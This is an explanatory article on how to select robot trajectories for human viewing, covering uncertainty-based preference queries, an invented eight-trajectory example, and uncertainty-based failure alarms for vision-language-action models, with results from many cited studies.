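# How to choose which robot trajectories to show a human: uncertainty, outcome measures, random sampling and similarity

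## What is selected, and what the human does with it

Trajectory selection means choosing which recordings of a robot's behaviour a person will watch when there are far more than they have time for. Researchers face this choice when they train robots from human judgements, explain a trained robot to its future users, or test one before release. Reading a trained robot's program helps very little, because it is usually a neural network with thousands of numerical parameters or more and no legible rules. People therefore judge the robot largely by watching it, and their conclusions depend on which recordings they see.

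### From a policy to a pool

Suppose a household robot with a wheeled base and one arm has to carry a mug from the kitchen table to a shelf. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes (camera images, the positions of its joints) into actions. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes a policy as π(s) = a when the same state s always yields the same action a, and as π(a|s), a probability for each action, when the policy involves chance. A *rollout* is one execution of the policy from start to finish, on the real robot or in simulation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions recorded during a rollout. A *clip*, which papers often call a "segment", is whatever part of a trajectory a person sees. Two rollouts of the same policy can differ a good deal because the mug is in a different place, somebody has moved a chair, or the policy itself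 involves chance.

The *pool* is the set of all trajectories open to selection, and it quickly grows large. *FARPLS* (2024), which describes a system that helps people label robot trajectories, starts from a public dataset for a single task, picking up a can and putting it down elsewhere. The dataset holds 4,600 trajectories, 3,900 of them machine-generated. At twenty seconds each, watching them all once would take more than 25 hours, and comparing every possible pair would mean more than ten million comparisons.

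The *viewing budget* is the number of trajectories, or minutes of video, that the person can manage. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a summary as a set T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩ of k clips, each made of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them, so the viewer watches k × l states in all. A budget of 3,000 states allows three clips of 1,000 states or thirty clips of 100. Long clips show how a situation arose, while short ones leave room for more situations. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, call this kind of work strategy summarization. Saulières counts 29 papers on summarising policies, most of which build their summaries from sequences of states and actions.

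### From rollout to response

Before trajectories can be selected, somebody runs the policy many times to create a pool of recordings. The pool contains only situations that those runs reached, so if no rollout had a toddler in the kitchen, no selection method can show one. A program then measures each trajectory. *FARPLS* uses, among others, the time the gripper takes to reach the can, the length of its path, its average speed and the greatest force it exerts. The *selection criterion* uses such measurements to choose which trajectories to show. Some criteria rank trajectories by the robot's uncertainty, the importance of its decisions or a measured outcome. Others draw at random, look for trajectories that are alike or unlike, or estimate what the viewer would learn.

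How the chosen clips are presented also matters. Roboticists usually play candidate motions one by one and have to remember them all, according to *Motion Comparator* (2024), which introduces a tool for comparing robot motions visually. In its example, a planner has produced five ways for an arm to move a water bottle. A plot of positions shows that one motion contains redundant movements, and a plot of rotations shows that another turns the bottle much more than the rest, so the roboticist examines only the other three in 3D. Such plots let people assess more motions in the same viewing time, at least if they can read the plots.

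In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 publications on robots that work with people and found four main formats for the viewer's response: preferences between items, ratings, corrections and demonstrations. More elaborate formats include reward sketching, in which the viewer draws a curve between 0 and 1 along a video's timeline to mark how far the task has progressed. In a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot moves around people, Coroiu and colleagues also found that feedback participants gave on their own initiative captured their sense of safety better than feedback the system prompted.

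*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that automatically reviews rollouts and sorts them by what their data may be used for. On a benchmark of 500 rollouts from 25 tasks, it sent 74, about one in seven, to an operator for inspection, and the operator changed 18 of them. Before any human changes, the automatic sorting matched the consensus of experts on 482 of the 500 rollouts. Whether such a scheme works depends on whether the 18 mismatches are among the 74 inspected rollouts, because the operator can't correct errors in rollouts that aren't selected for inspection.

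### Three jobs for the viewer

The person at the end of this process may be teaching the robot, learning to predict it, or looking for its failures.

A viewer who teaches the robot gives it labels or corrections to learn from. Often the system poses a *query*, typically two clips and the question of which is better. From many answers it fits a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly a person would rate a piece of behaviour. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They point out that a human verdict can apply to any task and is the label closest to what people intended, but that every verdict takes human effort, which is why so much work uses human verdicts to train automatic judges that need less of it. A clip is worth showing to this viewer if the answer would change what the robot learns, and a clip of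 the robot succeeding at something it has always done well teaches it almost nothing. Coroiu and colleagues note that systems which ask for preferences must pre-select relevant pairs, and that the options offered can strongly influence the feedback.

A viewer who will live or work with the robot needs a *mental model*, meaning beliefs about what it will do and where it will fail. These beliefs can't be observed directly, so one common test is to ask the viewer to predict the robot's actions. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned the policies of two robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivers a package and is penalized for driving through mud. Participants then predicted the robots' actions in environments they had not seen.

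Outside the laboratory, people use the same beliefs to decide whether to let the robot do the job at all. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and asked them to judge robots on 16 household tasks, using real evaluation data. Participants read different combinations of success rates and failure descriptions, said how confident they were, and then watched one video of a success or a failure, chosen with probabilities that matched the robot's real success rate. Only an estimated success rate for the task itself improved their forecasts, to 61.9% correct. Forecasting success every time would have done slightly better, since the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. However, the analysis counted neutral answers as forecasts of failure, so it may understate what people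 knew. Most participants still called the failure descriptions useful. Eight said they would like to watch the robot attempt the task repeatedly, which would require a larger viewing budget.

An engineer or auditor looking for failures needs to see the cases in which the robot did harm or nearly did, more than ordinary runs. *RoCUS* (2020), which presents a sampling method for understanding robot controllers, treats situations in which the robot moves very close to obstacles as crucial to judging the risk of collision. A record of successes alone can conceal these situations. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) tested automatic selection on a real robot arm, using 60 pools of five executions each. It counted a completion as clean only if the arm finished the task without a collision, contact with the wrong object or needless recovery movements. Of the trajectories the baseline method picked,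 75% completed the task but only 58% did so cleanly. Adding an automatic audit raised the clean share to 70%. In one pushing task, the reward model ranked a trajectory that hit an obstacle above one that did not, although both counted as completed.

### What viewers learn without being told

Whatever their task, viewers draw conclusions from what they see, including some that nobody intended. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways a person finds out what a robot has learned. *Implicit communication* is a by-product of teaching. If a robot arm shows one motion that carries a chair leg towards the table and another that carries it away, the teacher may infer that the robot has not yet learned where the leg goes. In *explicit communication*, designers deliberately extract a signal from the learned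 model for the person to read, such as a sentence, a decision tree or a coloured marker where the robot is unsure.

A set of clips can belong to either kind, depending on why it was chosen. The review counts methods as explicit if they search for critical states, where a different action would lead to a much worse outcome, and then show trajectories that pass through them. A recording of the household robot hovering over the mug is a by-product if the system shows it to get a label, but a message if the system shows it to inform the owner. The owner sees the same recording in both cases and may not be able to tell which it is.

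Habibian and colleagues also ran a case study in which 12 participants taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically correcting its movements. When they saw only the arm's movement, participants misread which chair leg it was heading for 35% of the time. They made no such mistakes when a monitor, or an augmented-reality headset together with a wristband, showed them the arm's next target and whether the arm was uncertain. This comparison favors explicit communication, since a marker on the next target nearly gives the answer away. Because of the misreadings, participants corrected the arm on a subtask it was not attempting, and it then placed the chair legs less accurately.

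The review notes that methods that learn from fewer labels save the teacher's time but also give the teacher fewer chances to see what the robot has learned.

### Why a criterion does not carry over from one job to another

An earlier experiment shows that the query that teaches a robot most can mislead the person about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high above the table to carry them. The query that teaches it most compares a motion that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and, as a result, does not stack them. The person's answer tells the robot which height to use, but the person sees a failure to stack and concludes that the robot is confused about stacking as well. To give the person a correct impression, the query should show two similar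 motions that both stack the dishes and differ only in height, but the answer would then tell the robot almost nothing new.

In simulations with 100 artificial users, users learned no more about the robot's learning from queries selected to inform the robot than from random queries. The robot also learned at about the same rate from queries selected to inform users as from random ones. The finding about what users learned deserves some caution, because the artificial users drew inferences using the same model of human reasoning that was used to generate the queries meant to inform them.

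The test with real people does not have that weakness, but it had only ten participants. Each taught a robot arm to stack dishes, once under each method, and could stop and deploy it after any of up to twelve queries. The robot had typically learned their preferences after two to four queries. When the queries served only the robot's learning, participants answered all twelve and never deployed it, whereas they deployed it after about six when the queries balanced both aims. A separate study by the same authors, with ten other participants, found no significant difference in how well people thought the two methods had learned their preferences. Measuring only the quality of the learned behaviour would therefore have missed the queries' effect on people's willingness to use the robot.

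A collection of the robot's worst runs helps an auditor but can mislead a buyer about how often things go wrong. A representative sample of runs suits the buyer, but when only a few can be shown, it will often contain none of the rare events the auditor is looking for. A measure of the robot's uncertainty can help a teacher choose what to label, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the robot makes with confidence.

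### An invented pool of eight trajectories

The pool below is invented and small enough to work through by hand. It contains eight rollouts in which the household robot tries to carry the mug to the shelf, each with a time limit of 60 seconds. The human can watch at most three of them.

| Trajectory | Disagreement score | Time (s) | Clearance (cm) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 21 | 40 | Success |
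| B | 0.06 | 22 | 38 | Success |
| C | 0.04 | 20 | 42 | Success |
| D | 0.08 | 23 | 35 | Success |
| E | 0.30 | 34 | 30 | Success |
| F | 0.33 | 35 | 28 | Success |
| G | 0.07 | 24 | 4 | Success, with a confident near miss |
| H | 0.22 | 60 | 25 | Failure |

The disagreement score measures how much several separately trained models differ in their predictions of what the robot should do. Time is the duration of the rollout. Clearance is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during the rollout, excluding objects it has to touch. Time and clearance are *rollout metrics*, computed from what happened, whereas the disagreement score describes the models.

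There are 56 ways to choose trajectories that fill the budget. In trajectory G, the models' predictions agreed while the arm passed 4 cm from a glass jug. In trajectory H, the robot ran out of time still holding the mug, and it stayed at least 25 cm from anything it could have hit.

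## Uncertainty as a guide to which trajectories need a human label

Trajectories F, E and H have the highest disagreement scores in the invented pool, so a viewer who can watch only three would watch those. The argument for this rule is that the models learn more from these labels. When separately trained models make different predictions, at least some of them must be wrong, and a human label helps show which. When they agree, a label will usually confirm their prediction and change little. Researchers have developed the idea furthest for preference queries, in which a person picks the better of two clips.

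### From choices to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, and much later work follows their procedure. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program discarded the query. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward, the numerical score that defines success in each task.

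The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison, turns the totals into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 0.5, a lead of 1 for the first clip gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the answers people gave.

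The formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better than the other. But people sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random.

A single reward model gives a probability for any pair of clips but doesn't show how reliable that probability is. The usual remedy is to train an *ensemble*, several models that each learn from a different random sample of the same answers. Christiano and colleagues used three. The models' predictions tend to converge where people have already answered many similar queries, but can diverge where answers are scarce. Their spread therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would reduce. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained an ensemble for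 physical robot arms from all three kinds of feedback and generated preference queries meant to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

### Four scores for the same pair of clips

To choose queries, a program draws many candidate pairs and has every model in the ensemble predict the person's answer to each. It scores each pair from those predictions and shows the person the highest-scoring pairs. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they showed. Four ways of computing the score are common.

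*Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of the models' probabilities, measured as a variance or standard deviation.

*Predictive entropy* measures how unpredictable the answer is. For a probability p, it equals H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95 and zero when p is 0 or 1. It can be computed from a single model's prediction or from the average prediction of an ensemble.

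*Volume removal* favours the query whose answer is expected to eliminate the largest share of possible reward functions. If the average prediction for two clips is p̄, the score is 1 − p̄² − (1−p̄)², which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p̄ is 0.5.

*Information gain* is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) interpret the first term as how unsure the system is about what the person will answer, and the second as how unsure the person will be when answering. Information gain is high when the system can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

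Three invented queries show how the scores come apart.

| Predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Entropy of the average (bits) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from every model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 from half the models, 0.95 from the rest | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 from every model | 0 | 0.29 | 0.095 | 0 |

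When every model predicts 0.5, they all give the two clips an equal chance of being preferred. Two nearly identical clips would produce this pattern, and a person could only guess between them. The answer also wouldn't help choose between the models, because they all gave it the same probability.

When half the models predict 0.05 and the rest 0.95, the average is again 0.5 and the entropy again 1 bit. But each model's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If the person prefers the first clip, Bayes' rule moves the odds between the two groups of models from 50:50 to 95:5. The person can probably answer, too, since every model predicts a clear preference.

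Entropy and volume removal give these two queries identical scores. Bıyık and colleagues proved that with K clips to choose from, the volume removal score can't exceed 1 − 1/K. K copies of the same clip reach that limit because the person is equally likely to pick any of them, so the least informative query possible ties for the best score. In practice the method works tolerably because the search for good queries usually stops at some other pair before it finds two identical clips, but it still tends to produce pairs that are hard to tell apart. In the paper's example, a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and volume removal leads to a comparison of 4.9 with 5.1. The answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but a person couldn't see the difference.

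Ensemble disagreement separates useful queries from those where the human's answer is a coin toss, and it takes one line of code to compute. However, it only approximates information gain. Predictions split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 have the same standard deviation as predictions split evenly between 0.01 and 0.21, but the second split gives about three times as much information (0.09 bits against 0.03), because an answer to which a model assigned a probability of only 0.01 is strong evidence against that model.

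Both scores are only as reliable as the ensemble that produces them. If every model predicts 0.5, the clips may really be alike, or the models may not yet have learned anything about the behaviour in them.

*Asking Easy Questions* reports that users found queries chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, in simulation and on a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) repeated the comparison with simulated and real users. Each participant answered 30 queries, 15 chosen by each method. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning.

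Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. It subtracts a penalty for each query from the query's expected information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every remaining query. The penalty can reflect the time an answer takes or the number of similar queries the person has already seen. The viewing budget would then depend on the value of the answers, but somebody still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's attention.

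### Comparisons with random queries

Random selection needs no ensemble or scoring, so selecting trajectories by uncertainty is worth the extra work only if it gives better results. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Christiano and colleagues replaced disagreement with random choice in one of several tests that removed a part of their system. They ran it on simulated robots, using 700 labels and five runs per task, and on Atari games, using 5,500 labels and mostly three runs. A program supplied the labels by comparing true rewards. Selecting by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. They called their disagreement score a crude approximation and thought the expected value of the information would be a better basis for selection.

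*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built a few years later, gave a more favourable result. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs for each way of selecting queries. Disagreement and entropy both beat random selection. Choosing pairs for coverage of the whole range of behaviour did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. The simulated teacher called two clips equal more often when uncertainty scores selected the pairs than when the other methods did, yet the robots trained on those pairs walked better.

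Later work has relied on this result. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), for instance, used disagreement in all its experiments because it had most reliably produced the best policies in the benchmark. But *B-Pref* compared selection methods on only one simulated robot, and Lee and colleagues themselves concluded that the effects of design choices vary from task to task.

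A newer test points to a small benefit from using uncertainty. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a separate reward model from each of several teachers whose preferences conflict. On a simulated running robot, the study compared random selection with selection by an entropy score from a candidate pool ten times larger than needed. Over five runs, the entropy score stayed modestly ahead throughout. Clip length made more difference. With 300 queries per teacher, clips of 1 or 35 steps led to faster learning at first, but progress levelled off after about 200,000 training steps, and clips of 50 steps overtook them. Adikari and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of queries, how much behaviour each query covers matters significantly more than which clips it contains.

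The same number of queries can require very different amounts of viewing, however. Three hundred pairs of 50-step clips contain 30,000 steps of behaviour, while 300 pairs of single steps contain 600. Christiano and colleagues had found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which time grew this way. Someone limited by viewing time rather than the number of queries should probably start there too, and treat the result from *LEMUR* as a warning against clips too short to follow.

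Two other papers from 2026 report larger gains, and both depart from a plain uncertainty score. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each pair of clips by taking the probabilities predicted for one of the clips and adding their mean to their standard deviation, which measures disagreement. It also ranks pairs across all the stored behaviour instead of within small random batches. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate over the course of training was 76.1% with this selection and 69.3% without it. Success rose on every task, but more than a third of the total gain came from a sweeping task with widely varying results. The method also beat disagreement and entropy on several harder tasks. With queries chosen by entropy, average success at opening a door was 0.1%.

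It is not obvious why the score works. In the invented queries, it gives 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 to the pair on which the models disagree and 0.95 + 0 = 0.95 to the pair on which they all predict 0.95, although the second pair's information gain is zero. Swapping the two clips in that second pair lowers its score to 0.05. The improvement therefore can't come from information about the reward alone. Nabail and colleagues say that the score favours high-value behaviour, which helps the robot plan. A label on good behaviour may also be more useful to a robot that is about to attempt more of it.

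Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that has already learned something from demonstrations. A person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but ignore how close the mug comes to somebody sitting nearby. The robot then learns a definite but wrong preference about that distance, and the first queries chosen by ordinary information gain go toward correcting it. The new method first sorts the features of the task into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, erases what they suggested about the neglected ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. The formula for information gain stays the same, but nearly all the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the queries mostly concern them too.

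In simulation, after five queries, the reward was on average 13.0% higher than with standard information gain across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The gap was 11.3% after ten queries and largest after four, at 30.8%. Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten queries per task about a simulated coffee-carrying arm. In half the conditions, participants read a sentence that named the feature the robot was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it. The corrected starting beliefs and the sentence each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them worked best. With the sentence, participants found the queries easier, and their workload ratings fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The researchers gave the system a perfect diagnosis of what the demonstrations had neglected, which a real robot would have to infer.

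In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance under the instruction to focus on a named feature peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much the named feature should count.

These results suggest that uncertainty scores often help, sometimes considerably when labels are very scarce. But a disagreement or entropy score used alone may gain little over random choice, and occasionally does worse. Most of the comparisons also use simulated teachers, which don't tire and can detect differences in reward too small for a person to see.

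### Clips that people can't compare

An ambiguous pair can still be useful if the person can answer "equal", because that answer trains the reward model to give two different-looking motions the same score. This may be why the ties in *B-Pref* did no harm. Christiano and colleagues also noted that ties remain informative as long as they aren't too common.

When an interface forces a choice, guesses enter the data as firm preferences. Lee and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and both of the learning methods they tested often performed poorly as a result. Selecting trajectories by uncertainty can make such errors more frequent, because people see more close calls. A simple precaution is to allow an "about equal" answer, as Bıyık and colleagues did in their model.

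Sometimes a clip is hard to judge because it leaves out context. When real people supplied the labels for the Atari game Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. An ensemble cannot detect this difficulty because it computes its predictions from the recorded states and actions, which may be clear even when a two-second video confuses the viewer.

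### Behaviour that the robot no longer produces

A robot improves as it trains, but its old recordings stay in the pool. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this explains why elaborate selection often barely beats random choice. The reward models may disagree most about behaviour that the current policy never produces. Labelling that behaviour makes the reward model more accurate overall but doesn't help the robot with what it is doing now.

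In Hu and colleagues' demonstration, a point has to cross a ten-by-ten square to a goal, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. They compared training with random queries, with queries chosen by disagreement, and with a rule that drew only on recent trajectories. Plots of the selected clips showed that random selection and disagreement typically picked behaviour from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. The rule based on recent trajectories led to much faster learning. It requires almost no change to the program, which only has to shrink the store of recordings it draws from. In simulated walking and running tasks, the results got worse when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store instead.

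An earlier result from Christiano and colleagues fits this account. When they collected all their queries at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies.

*LEMUR* drew its clips from a phase of broad exploration before the main training began, yet on the running robot its policies earned more than 90% of the reward achieved by training directly on the true rewards. Perhaps old recordings do little harm if they are varied enough. Adikari and colleagues didn't compare them with recent ones, so this result doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier finding.

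Whether such a query is wasted also depends on what the viewer is for. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer gives it advice about not harming people, which doesn't help the robot's grasp. But a safety auditor might consider that query the most useful one, and a pool restricted to recent behaviour could leave it out.

Recordings of bad behaviour are useful because reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour tend to overrate behaviour that people would reject. In their user study, Merker and colleagues showed people simulated motions, because running arbitrary ones on a physical arm is unsafe. Screening out the dangerous motions instead would have left people with only acceptable behaviour to judge.

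### Near-duplicate queries

Systems usually send queries to the viewer in batches, up to 200 at a time in *B-Pref*'s walking experiments. A program that scores each pair separately doesn't account for overlap between pairs. If the ensemble's members disagree about one odd movement, every pair that contains a version of it gets a high score.

Suppose, for example, that a batch contains two copies of the invented query that splits the models. Each scores 0.71 bits, so together they seem to be worth 1.43. But once the first answer has moved the odds to 95:5, the second copy is worth only about 0.17 bits. Even that is too high, since it assumes that the person judges the pair afresh, and most people would just repeat their answer.

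The same thing happens in the eight-trajectory pool. F and E have almost the same disagreement score, duration and clearance, and both end in success. If both show the same hesitation, the second recording uses a third of the viewing budget and adds very little. The simplest remedy is to show one, retrain the models and recompute the scores, but the person then has to wait between queries. The alternative is to select a varied batch, though Lee and colleagues found that adding a coverage step to their uncertainty scores did not improve results on the walking task.

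### Confident errors

Trajectory G, the near miss with the glass jug, ranks fifth by disagreement, behind D, an uneventful success. The viewer would have to watch five trajectories to reach G, and would have no reason to expect anything notable in it.

The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because they typically share a design and learn from overlapping data. If no demonstration or label involved a fragile object beside the path, all the models may have missed its importance. Information gain does not reveal such shared errors either, because it is zero whenever every model predicts 0.95, even if the person would strongly disagree.

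Merker and colleagues produced a case like this with a physical robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter (a box stood in for the cat in the simulated model of the room). When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, ten queries chosen by standard information gain failed to correct the error. The arm carried the knife substantially closer to the cat than it did under the new method. Random queries did no better. Part of the reason was that few trajectories in the pool stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that could teach the robot to balance the two were rare.

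The new method avoided the error because it separately checked which features the demonstrations had controlled. That check can wrongly mark a well-taught feature as neglected, in which case the system discards good information and needs extra queries to recover it. The check also covers only the features on a list that someone has supplied, so if distance to the jug isn't on the list, no query will be about the jug.

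For a viewer labelling clips to improve the robot, F, E and H are still a defensible choice, though something different could perhaps replace F or E. A viewer looking for danger needs a criterion that accounts for the jug. The disagreement score can also serve as an alarm that calls a person while the robot is moving, but it would not have gone off in trajectory G.

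## Uncertainty as an alarm that calls a human during a rollout

An alarm that called a person whenever the disagreement score passed 0.2 would go off in trajectories E, F and H of the invented pool. In E and F, the robot would have succeeded anyway. In H, the call might have saved the task, but only if it came while the robot still had time to put the mug on the shelf. Labeling for training can wait until somebody is free, but a live alarm has to bring a person to the right robot early enough to change the outcome. Every needless call also takes that person away from something else.

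Most recent research on such alarms concerns *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the corn in the pot", and outputs movements for the robot. Developers start with a network trained on images and text, add a component that produces actions, and train the combined network on recordings of robots at work. The same network can then attempt many tasks, including some that nobody has demonstrated. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, gives typical success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks but 30–60% on new ones.

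### From a score to an alarm

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, follow a typical procedure. At each time step t, a program computes a score uₜ that ought to rise when the robot is in trouble. Single scores are noisy, so the program averages the five most recent ones:

Uₜ = (uₜ₋₄ + uₜ₋₃ + uₜ₋₂ + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ) / 5

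The alarm goes off the first time Uₜ exceeds a threshold δ.

To set the threshold, Lee and Har take the highest smoothed score from each of 50 successful rollouts that they have not used for anything else. They want at most 5% of successful rollouts to raise an alarm, so they sort the 50 peaks from lowest to highest and use number ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, the second highest, as the threshold. This is a form of *conformal prediction*. If a new successful rollout takes place under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions below, between or above the old peaks. Only the top two positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or about 4%.

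The calculation uses the peak of each rollout because a long rollout has many chances for a false alarm. If each of 100 steps independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful rollouts would have at least one.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of failures the alarm will catch, and it no longer holds when conditions change. *SAFE* lets the threshold vary during a rollout because a score may normally rise during a difficult grasp. Lee and Har kept their threshold constant because an unfamiliar scene can slow the robot down, so that step 40 of one rollout no longer corresponds to step 40 of another.

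### What the score can measure

*Token entropy* takes almost no extra computation in VLAs that produce movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces words. It is high when no token is clearly the most likely next one. On its own, it is a poor predictor of failure. *SAFE* measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. In simulations with two VLAs, average token entropy scored 48% on familiar tasks and 54% on new ones.

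Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) argue in *INSIGHT* that the useful information is in how uncertainty changes along the sequence of tokens, and that averaging destroys it. For every token, they computed the entropy, the probability of the chosen token and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network took the whole sequence as input and predicted whether the robot needed help at that step. They tested it on 160 rollouts of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot, with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. An expert had labelled each step by whether the robot's action contributed to the task. The network found 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. A conformal threshold on entropy found 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified, and it called for help at least once in every rollout, including the successful ones.

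Step-by-step labels take an expert's time, so Karli and colleagues also trained a version using only each rollout's outcome. It predicted which rollouts would fail with 81% accuracy, but found only 19% of the steps that needed help. The version trained on step-by-step labels did worse when objects and positions changed, finding 43% of the steps that needed help across 469 such rollouts.

*The spread among sampled actions* suits VLAs that have no token probabilities. Many newer models turn random noise into a smooth movement, so different noise gives different movements for the same scene. A program can sample five or ten movements and measure how far they diverge. FIPER, a monitor that Römer and colleagues presented in 2025, computes the entropy of the gripper positions in such samples and also checks whether the scene is unfamiliar. The samples can also diverge when nothing is wrong, for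 example when there are two good ways to reach a mug.

*Distance from familiar internal representations* ignores the actions. A VLA turns each scene into a long list of numbers before producing a movement, and a monitor can measure how much the new list differs from earlier ones. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with coin flips. It attaches random flips, scored +1 or −1, to every step of the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict them. Since the flips are unpredictable, the network does best by giving the average of the flips for each situation. For a situation that occurred n times, the square of that average is 1/n on average, which is 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred a hundred times. A large output therefore signals unfamiliarity. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal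 before a grasp and a bad sign after it. A final formula, fitted on rollouts with known outcomes, converts the output into a probability of success.

*Disagreement after small parameter changes* imitates an ensemble, which would take a lot of compute for models of this size. Lee and Har make four copies of the VLA, slightly change some of the parameters in each at random, and compare the movements that the original and the copies propose. Only the original controls the robot. The small changes should hardly affect the proposed movements where the training data leave little doubt about what to do.

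*Learned failure predictors* learn from both successful and failed rollouts. *SAFE* trains a small network on the VLA's internal representations to distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones. It treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the highest score in a failed rollout exceed the highest score in a successful one, so the network has to learn which steps indicate failure. Both methods need failed rollouts, and collecting them can damage equipment.

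### Which signals catch failures

Park and colleagues compared four of these approaches on ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark, with some tasks held out of training. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't. An alarm that always or never goes off scores 50%.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
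|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 51% | 52% |
| Spread of sampled actions (FIPER's entropy) | 61% | 60% |
| Distance to the nearest familiar representations | 76% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, better version | 82% | 78% |
| *Hide-and-Seek* | 85% | 83% |

The two predictors trained to recognise failure score higher than the other methods, although the distance measure also had access to failed rollouts. On a real robot arm, *Hide-and-Seek* reached 91% and 97% on new tasks in two sets, compared with 80% and 88% for *SAFE*.

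Lee and Har tested methods that need no examples of failure on over 6,000 simulated rollouts in which they had moved objects, altered the surroundings or changed the objects' appearance. Their parameter changes gave a balanced accuracy of 76%, against 71% for both ways of measuring the spread among sampled actions. The ranking changed on a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and now faced a black one. *Random network distillation*, another measure of unfamiliarity, did best at 91%, while parameter changes reached 83%. In Park and colleagues' simulations with one VLA, random network distillation had barely beaten guessing. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may track failure more closely in a single, tightly controlled task. The gap could also be partly luck, because the test included only 20 failures.

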